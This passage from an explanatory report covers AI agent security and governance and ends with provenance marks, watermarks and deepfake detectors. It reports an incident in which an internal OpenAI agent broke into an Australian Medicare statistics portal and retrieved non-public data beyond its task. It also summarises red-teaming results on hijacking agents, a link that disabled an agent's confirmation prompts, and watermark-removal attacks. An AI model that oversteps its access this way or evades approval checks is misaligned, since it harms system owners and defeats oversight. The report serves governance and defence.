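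Repetition also matters when an attack's success rate looks low. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 22% over 25 attempts and about 63% over 100. The procurement agent opens every invoice it receives, so an attacker can try again with little effort. Limiting repeated messages from one sender would help a little, until the attacker changed addresses.

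CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a much larger public competition held about a year later. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, including agents that write code or operate a computer. Every model failed at least once, but with an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, that proves only that none was immune. The more useful finding for buyers is that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and that more capable models weren't consistently safer.

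Some attacks also worked across several models and situations. Those that succeeded against resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If a company has two agents approve each payment, the same attack may therefore fool both, even if they use models from different suppliers. A fixed rule, such as requiring a matching purchase order, is a more independent check than a second agent.

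Both sets of results mainly measure how well models resist hostile instructions. CAISI lists testing defences against new attacks as future work, and neither set measures how much expiring credentials, permission checks or restricted tools reduce the damage. The case for those controls rests on how they work. A payment tool with no field for an account number will block that fraud whether attackers hijack the agent 1% or 81% of the time. The benefit of monitoring or memory checks is much harder to predict without a test. A useful experiment would run the same attacks against agents with and without each control, and count how often money or data left the company.

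## Human approval, accountability and legal duties

A payment tool can reject an unknown account number, but it can't verify that a printing firm did the £4,000 of work it billed for. A person has to judge that, and someone has to be accountable if that judgement is wrong. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers human approval and accountability in more detail than the Five Eyes guidance does.

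### Singapore's framework

IMDA arranges its advice under four headings, which it calls dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront: decide whether a task suits an agent, then limit the agent's tools, data and freedom.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable: settle who is responsible for what, and make sure that people who approve actions really examine them.
- Implement technical controls and processes: build in controls, test the agent, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
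- Enable end-user responsibility: tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and train those who work with it.

These follow the order of a project, but IMDA expects organisations to return to earlier ones when needed. If monitoring finds something unusual, organisations should reassess the risk and perhaps narrow the agent's permissions.

The framework lists five kinds of harm, and the procurement agent could cause all of them. It could pay the wrong amount (an erroneous action) or skip an approval that company policy requires (an unauthorised action). It could keep favouring certain suppliers without good reason (a biased or unfair action), or show one supplier another's prices (a data breach). It could also crash a supplier's ordering system by sending it too many requests (disruption to connected systems). False statements fit this list awkwardly because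 it is about actions. If the picture desk's agent reports that a fake flood photograph is genuine, "erroneous action" is the nearest heading, though IMDA's examples are appointments on the wrong date and flawed code.

IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What it would mean for the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A buyer reviews and approves every action |
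| Agent and human collaborate | The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the buyer can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | The agent pays without asking, and someone may audit the payments later |

The third level's name is misleading because people approve far more at the first level. A company can also put one agent at different levels for different actions, for example by letting it read invoices freely but not pay them.

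Version 1.5, from May 2026, added risks that arise when agents interact. A customer-service agent might offer refunds that a second agent, built to protect revenue, keeps blocking. IMDA also added system complexity and the use of agents from outside suppliers as factors in its risk assessment. It now advises companies to review changes to an agent before making them, and warns that staff may forget how to do the work themselves. Much of the new material consists of company case studies. They are useful for seeing what companies do, but they are self-reported and contain little evidence of how many harmful actions the companies' controls prevented.

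### Which tasks to give an agent

IMDA judges whether a task suits an agent by how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. The harm depends on how much error the field tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Mistakes become more likely with more autonomy, harder tasks and more complex systems. Access to outside systems increases both the potential harm and the likelihood of a mistake, because it lets the agent do damage elsewhere and exposes it to hostile text.

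Dayos, a business software company, applied a similar test to its own IT support. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

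Dayos classes password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is questionable because a company can't undo what an impostor read before it reset the password again. The score should therefore depend on what the account gives access to.

IMDA's test allows more than the rule from ASD's ACSC and its partners, which limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rule would exclude several of the uses in Singapore's framework, including two that involve sensitive information but limit what the agents can see or do. At Bank of Singapore, agents read clients' tax filings and dividend statements and draft memos on the source of the clients' wealth. The agents can't decide anything, and staff check the memos. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its payroll. Separate secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never sees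 them. The hardware also blocks any action outside limits that the human resources director has set.

The strict rule also fits poorly with the rest of the document, which opens by stating that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". If everyone followed the rule, much of the later advice, such as human approval for high-impact actions, would be unnecessary.

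The rule is not workable as a general ban, because even an assistant that only sorts email or arranges meetings sees sensitive information. Companies also seem to use a different limit, which is how many steps an agent runs before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

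The rule works better as a starting point. The agencies also advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, widen an agent's access gradually, and prevent an agent approved for such tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself. If the rule is a starting point, whoever wants to use an agent for payroll has to show that the limits on the agent work. IMDA's factors then help with the cases that the strict rule would forbid.

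### Approval checkpoints

An approval checkpoint requires an agent to stop until a person allows its next action. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. Users can add their own, such as for any purchase above a certain amount. ASD's ACSC adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

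As with other limits, the software around the agent should enforce the approval checkpoint instead of relying on a written instruction to ask first. It also has to protect the setting that turns the checkpoint on, since a malicious link could switch off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation.

Reviewers also need requests they can understand. IMDA recommends a short description that makes the risk clear, instead of pages of logs. For a complicated plan, letting the reviewer edit it may be better than offering only "approve" or "reject". For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for approving or rejecting.

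Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking, but by default it needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a system command can be permanent within a project, though the software can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, but the explanation may be inaccurate, so a careful programmer still has to read the command.

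### Automation bias and overload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. IMDA notes that this bias grows when a system has been reliable, so an agent that is right 99 times may get little scrutiny the hundredth time. Overload is a separate problem, because even a sceptical reviewer needs time to check the agent's work.

Suppose two reviewers each spend six hours a day on an agent's requests. If the agent makes 600 requests a day, they can spend an average of 72 seconds on each. That may be enough to check the amount on an invoice, but it is probably not enough to find out whether the supplier did the work.

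If only the riskiest 5% of actions need approval, the reviewers see 30 requests and can spend 24 minutes on each. The other 570 actions go ahead without human review, including any that the software wrongly rates as low-risk, so most of the protection depends on the rating.

OWASP recommends this kind of division to keep reviewers from being overwhelmed (T10), with low-risk decisions automated and high-risk anomalies sent to people. It also suggests adjusting the threshold to the risk and the system's confidence. But an attacker can exploit the division in two ways. Sending 300 extra requests that look high-risk would cut the review time for each from 24 minutes to just over two. The attacker could also avoid review by making a harmful action look routine.

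Besides flooding, OWASP's scenarios for T10 include an attacker compromising the reviewers' screen to hide the detail that matters. Extra review time wouldn't help in that case. An attacker could also introduce inconsistencies until reviewers no longer trust the system, which makes their oversight less effective.

Randomly checking actions rated low-risk partly makes up for errors in the ratings. Suppose three of the 570 unreviewed actions each day are really high-risk, and reviewers check 30 of the 570 at random. On one day, they have about a 15% chance of picking at least one of the three. Over 20 working days, the chance of picking at least one such action rises to about 96%. The company would probably learn within a month that its ratings are wrong, provided the reviewers recognise the problem, but by then most of the harmful actions would have gone through.

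IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent rarely proposes a wrong action. A company can find out which by inserting a few harmless but deliberately wrong test requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. When no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

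### How well people catch agents' errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them with a "silent" defect in two. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

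The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time leads to better review, because fixing a defect also takes time. Still, 72 seconds per request looks short by comparison, even though checking an invoice is different work. At 10.8 minutes each, the two reviewers in the example could handle about 66 of their 600 requests.

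A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six participants, so it is imprecise. If the pattern holds, a company can't rely on one visible failure to keep its reviewers careful for long.

Programming expertise also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This supports IMDA's advice to choose reviewers who know the subject. For example, an experienced buyer may judge invoices better than someone who uses agents every day.

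Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When people reviewed a long record of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged such an interface by its users' opinions could easily overestimate how well it worked.

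*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing only an agent's output and must also supervise it while it works. That makes sense for irreversible actions such as payments, since a later review can't undo them. But supervising every step takes even more attention than reviewing results, and attention is already scarce.

A better agent can reduce the review load, but its accuracy alone may not show by how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 600 requests a day, that would be about 235 reviews for the first system and 178 for the second. Buyers should therefore ask how well a system identifies cases where it may be wrong.

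Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in research on human oversight generally. People in an experiment don't lose money or a job if they miss a defect, which might make them less careful than real reviewers. But they also work for an hour or two rather than every day for a year, which might make them more careful. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a person's approval makes an action safe, but they can't be used to predict how many bad payments a particular finance team would stop.

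### Who answers for harm

IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Several other companies may have contributed, including the model developer, the platform provider and the application builder. The table simplifies this to three roles, using the online shop's agent as an example.

| Role | What it controls | What it might answer for |
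|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model or agent, its safeguards and its default settings | A defect in the product, or a broken promise to the shop about security or performance |
| Deployer (the shop) | The agent's task, permissions, checkpoints and monitoring | The agent's actions towards customers |
| User (an employee or customer) | The request and, in some cases, the approval | Deliberate misuse, or ignoring a clear duty to check |

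The law varies by country, but a company can't count on avoiding liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a shop whose agent invents a 90-day return period should still expect the customer to hold the shop responsible. Whether the shop can then recover the money from its supplier depends largely on their contract, so IMDA advises agreeing on terms for security, performance and data protection in advance.

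The European Union's newer product liability directive treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to harm such as injury, damaged property and lost private data. A company whose agent pays a fraudster would have to rely on other law, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or provide compensation to companies.

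The deploying company also needs to divide responsibility internally. IMDA makes senior managers responsible for deciding what agents may be used for, product teams for building and testing them, security teams for protective measures, and users for following policy and reporting problems. ASD's ACSC similarly wants written policies to identify who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

Managers should bear much of the responsibility for a mistaken approval if they gave the reviewer 72 seconds and no access to the delivery records, even though the last person to click "approve" is easy to blame. A fair arrangement gives reviewers enough time and information, and the power to stop the agent.

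### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act

These three documents turn such responsibilities into duties or routines, but they have different legal force.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and audits through which an organisation manages its use of AI. Its controls include keeping event logs, giving staff a way to report concerns and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. An independent body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so it doesn't prove that a particular agent resists prompt injection or that its human reviewers catch errors.

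NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published as version 1.0 in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose and possible effects, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers the response to risks. Defining human oversight is part of "map", and being able to switch a system off is part of "manage". The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify compliance with it. Version 1.0 predates most of today's agents and its successor is still a draft, so organisations have to work out for themselves what an outcome such as "human oversight" means for an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day.

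The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that shortlists candidates would normally be high-risk, while the procurement agent and the picture desk's agent probably would not. The Act's duty to mark synthetic content doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk.

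For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, who uses it:

- Logging: the provider must build the system so that it records events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- Oversight: the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
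- Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd: at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects.

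Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check the current consolidated text of the Act before planning around these dates. The Act's duties for deployers don't cover purely personal uses of AI, so they would not have applied to Andrew's gym booking.

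### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

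OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

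The danger in the medical spending research came from what the agent could access and how it pursued the task. The task itself sounds like the low-risk, non-sensitive kind that the Five Eyes agencies recommend, which is a good reason to prefer IMDA's longer list of factors to a risk label based on the task alone.

Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show where the time went:

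| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 92 |

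The longest delay came before OpenAI documented the breach. Its staff discovered it while retrospectively reviewing billions of test and training runs. Human approval could not have covered that many runs. Even if software had flagged one run in 100,000, people would have had to read 10,000 runs for every billion. A technical block on unapproved websites during tests would have been more practical and would have stopped this agent without anyone having to notice it.

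OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. A legal deadline could have shortened this delay. The EU AI Act, for example, generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. Counting from 12 August, a similar rule would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. The EU rule itself probably wouldn't have covered this breach, because it applies only to high-risk systems and to incidents with serious consequences, such as injury or major disruption to critical infrastructure.

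The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but drew attention to the flaw in the portal. The government also needed to know that an American company's agent had exploited that flaw without anyone telling it to. A report of an agent incident should therefore state what the agent was asked to do, what it did instead, which safeguards were missing and whether it might have done the same elsewhere.

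The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it calls the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticises the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious cyber activity and not for an incident like this one. Officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they were unsure how novel it was, and a reporting deadline for companies would not fix that delay.

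The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It was also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) is firmer than the recommendation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so the details of any reporting duty are not yet settled.

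The most important detail is what triggers a report. A rule that covered only leaks of personal information, or only serious damage, might have missed the Medicare breach. A rule that covered every unexpected action by an agent would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent gains access to someone else's system without permission, whether or not it takes anything. That rule would have applied to the Medicare portal as soon as OpenAI identified the breach.

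## Provenance marks, labels and detectors

Under the EU AI Act, most systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark their output as synthetic. Marks are one way to find out whether the picture desk's flood photograph is synthetic. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of the file's history, and an image generator can hide a watermark in every image it makes. If the photograph has neither, a detector can look for traces that a generator left by accident.

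### Content Credentials from camera to reader

Content Credentials are signed records of how someone made and edited a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Suppose a news agency's photographer takes the flood picture with a camera that supports it:

1. The camera records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the time, the camera model and the fact that a camera captured the image. An AI image generator would record here that a model made it.
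2. The camera calculates a hash of the image data, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects an agent's log. Changing one pixel changes the hash.
3. It ties the assertions and the hash together in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a name. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera saves inside the file.
4. An editor at the agency crops the picture. The editing program adds a second manifest, which lists the original as an "ingredient", records the crop and has its own hash and signature.

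When the file reaches the picture desk, checking software recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. If all three checks pass, nobody has changed the file since the last signature. If only the issuer is unknown, the file is still unchanged, but nobody the desk trusts vouches for the signer's name. If the hash doesn't match, the file was altered after signing, possibly by a forger or by a website that shrank the picture to save space.

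The trusted list matters because anyone can create a key and sign with it. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (8 July 2026) has a chapter on the coalition's conformance programme, which assesses products and certificate issuers.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The signer is often the company that made the camera or software, so the signature may carry that company's name rather than the photographer's. It also can't show whether the picture or its caption is true. A photographer can stage a scene, point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake, or submit a genuine picture of last year's flood with a false caption.

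The signing device can also be at fault. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user showed that the multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image from another source. Software that checked only the signature would have accepted the image, so checkers also need to confirm that the certificate hasn't been revoked. Revocation also removes trusted status from honest users' genuine pictures.

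### When a platform strips the record

Many platforms compress pictures on upload and discard the data attached to the file, including the manifest. A reader who downloads the flood picture from such a platform gets no warning. The checking software finds no credential, just as it would for a picture that never had one.

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether platforms label AI-made videos, using one from OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials. Its reporters uploaded the video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real footage, in a description they had to open. In a larger audit the same month, the publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on several platforms and found that only 30% were correctly labeled, even though the posters weren't trying to hide anything. The audit used only synthetic posts, so it didn't measure how often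 platforms wrongly label real content as AI-made.

*Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, recommends "Durable" Content Credentials, which can be recovered after a platform removes the manifest. These add a watermark to the picture and store a fingerprint of it in a database, and a checker can use either one to find the record. The fingerprint is designed to match compressed copies, so it may also match a slightly doctored one. The desk should therefore compare its copy with the original by eye before relying on the record.

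A missing mark is almost no evidence of whether a picture is synthetic. Suppose 2% of the pictures sent to the desk are synthetic, 30% of those still have a mark, and the genuine ones have none. Finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 2% to about 1.4%. A rule that rejected unsigned pictures would also reject most genuine ones, because most cameras in use don't sign their pictures.

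### Watermarks and the test behind them

A watermark is part of the content, so removing the file's metadata doesn't remove it. In an image, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text, it is a slight bias in the choice of words.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for watermarking text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then makes green tokens somewhat more likely to be picked. Readers don't notice the difference. A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without needing the model.

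Detection is then a statistical test. If the lists are equal in size, a human writer who knows nothing about them will hit green about half the time. For a text of T tokens of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. In 200 tokens, chance gives about 100 green ones, with a typical variation of seven either way. A text with 140 has a z of 5.7, and a human would write one like it only about once in 100 million attempts.

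The provider has to choose how many green tokens a text must contain before the detector flags it. If the threshold is 129 for a 200-token text, the detector will wrongly flag about one human text in 35,000. If the watermark makes 70% of tokens green on average, the detector will miss about 4% of marked texts. These calculations treat tokens as independent, and the error rates are higher for predictable text, such as a list of capital cities, where the model has little choice of words.

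Editing can make a watermark much harder to detect. If someone rewrites the text so that half of its tokens are green only by chance, the expected green count falls from 140 to 120. This is below the threshold, so the detector now misses about 90% of such texts, while its false-alarm rate stays the same. With 1,000 tokens and an equally strict threshold, it would still catch about 99% of texts rewritten this way, so a watermark is much better evidence for a long report than for a social media post.

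Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, tested an attack on image watermarks that needs neither the secret key nor access to the detector. After the attack, the most resistant watermark they tried was detectable in only 43% of images. An attacker can also try to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph. A politician who wants to discredit the photograph could then cite the watermark as evidence that it was AI-generated, so even a positive result is worth checking when somebody has a motive to forge the mark.

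A watermark checker normally detects only one provider's watermark. If Google's checker finds no watermark in a picture, it may still come from another company's generator, or from an open model whose user turned the watermark off.

### Detectors that look for traces

Other detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the content. Developers train a classifier on genuine and synthetic examples to tell them apart, using clues such as unusual noise in an image, lips that don't quite match the sound, or the rhythm of a text. The classifier gives each item a score, and the user sets the threshold above which an item counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine items.

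The classifier learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Compression also makes detection harder because it discards the fine detail that contains many of these traces.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated on social media and that users had submitted to a checking service during 2024. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compared with older test sets, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which would bring a detector that had scored near 1 close to guessing.

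Chandra and colleagues found that commercial detectors, and open-source ones given further training on the new material, did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. The drop reflects the combined effect of new generators, compression and different subject matter, which the study doesn't separate. Generators have also changed a great deal since 2024. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the date and source of the test material.

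Text detectors vary even more. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best commercial detector, Pangram, had false-alarm and miss rates close to zero, and they stayed low on short passages and on text disguised by a "humanizer" tool. The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 30% and 69% of human texts, depending on the type of text. Results for one detector therefore can't be generalized to others.

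Untrained people are an unreliable fallback for judging whether images are real. In an online quiz that Microsoft reported in 2025, about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if synthetic items are rare. Suppose the picture desk receives 10,000 items, of which 200 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It therefore flags 180 synthetic items and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, so only 27% of its 670 flags are correct.

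The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| The detector catches 99% of synthetic items | 688 | 198 | 29% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.5% of genuine items | 229 | 180 | 79% |
| Half of the items are synthetic | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |

Cutting false alarms makes a detector's flags much more reliable, whereas catching more fakes hardly improves them. The last row also shows how a supplier can truthfully report that 95% of its detector's flags are right, because test sets are often half synthetic, unlike most newsroom inboxes.

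The 9,330 unflagged items include 20 synthetic ones, or about 0.2%. That is an improvement on the 2% in the whole inbox, but the 20 may include the most skilful fakes, which are the most likely to matter.

In this example, a flag raises the chance that a picture is synthetic from 2% to 27%. That justifies a closer look, but it is too weak a reason to reject the picture, let alone accuse the photographer. An agent that automatically rejected every flagged picture would block 490 genuine ones along with 180 fakes. Checking all 670 by hand would take about 112 hours at ten minutes each. A second detector could reduce this work, but probably by less than its error rates suggest, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

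### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and imposes four duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain these duties in detail. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
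|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system that interacts with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a form software can read, and make it detectable | Standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter the input |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | Some law enforcement |
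| Deployer that makes deepfakes, or publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | For text, human review combined with editorial responsibility |

Lawmakers gave providers of generative systems already on the market extra time for the marking duty only. That period ended on 2 December 2026, so these providers must now mark their systems' output too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

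The European Commission interprets the exceptions to the marking duty as covering translations and spelling corrections, but not summaries. Releasing a system as open source doesn't remove the duty. The definition of a deepfake includes realistic depictions of people and events that never existed, so it would cover a convincing picture of an invented flood.

The forger who made that picture might not have to label it, because people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the labelling duty, even if they post a deepfake on social media. The company whose generator they used must mark the picture, but Article 50 does not require a platform that merely distributes it to keep the mark, because the platform is neither provider nor deployer. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the tests by The Washington Post and Indicator suggest that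 many marks disappear at this stage. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce the risks from deceptive content.

### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet the duties to mark and label such content. The final text dates from 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

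Because no single technique is good enough by itself, the code generally requires both digitally signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files like PDFs. Plain text on a website or in a chat can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs neither. Signatories must provide a free way to check for their marks, though some small providers may charge heavy users other than media organisations and fact-checkers.

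A checker must, where feasible, state whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, so that an editor can weigh it. It must delete an uploaded picture after checking it, which matters when the picture comes from a confidential source. The picture desk can also ask for a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time, and keep it as evidence of what the desk knew before publication.

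The code's drafters did not consider detectors that work without marks "mature enough" to meet the legal requirements, so the code makes these detectors optional and allows providers to limit access to verified experts.

It is vaguer about errors. Signatories must measure false alarms and misses, and must test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate removal. But Bontcheva and colleagues ask for "low error rates" without setting a maximum, and companies may use their own benchmarks until common ones exist. Two signatories could therefore both comply while having very different miss rates, so a newsroom that wants to rely on a checker should ask for its error rates.

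For now, someone who finds no metadata in a picture may have to try each provider's watermark checker. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a remedy, such as a shared checker or a public "signpost" in the content that shows which checker to use. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, reads the code as also encouraging publishers to add more detailed information to C2PA manifests.

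The European Commission (2026) records that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, including 103 that signed the section for providers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI, which both offer popular image generators, are not on the list but must still obey Article 50.

Signatories that publish deepfakes or unreviewed AI text must attach a visible label based on the letters "AI". The EU offers a free icon with the word "generated" or "modified", because people in its user tests noticed and understood versions with a word better. The label covers only the content's origin, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that it isn't meant to indicate whether the content is trustworthy. It may therefore be required on an accurate storm warning written by AI but not on a false caption written by a person.

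### Guidance from NIST and the cyber agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the four agencies' guidance on Content Credentials on 30 January. The guidance recommends ways to preserve provenance information and stresses that many organisations need to adopt the technology, since a credential is useful only if every program that handles the file between the camera and the reader keeps it. Organisations are not required to follow the guidance.

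Canada and the UK later published *Public content provenance for organizations* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security) for organisations that want a verifiable record of what they have published. A ministry that signs all its announcements can't stop someone from forging one, but journalists can quickly confirm that the forgery isn't the ministry's.

NIST's November 2024 report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), surveys provenance records, watermarks, labels and detectors, along with ways to test them and to prevent sexual abuse imagery. NIST concludes that no technique is sufficient alone, and the EU code's later rule on two layers of marks is based on the same conclusion. The report is an overview of methods, so an organisation can't comply with it or violate it.

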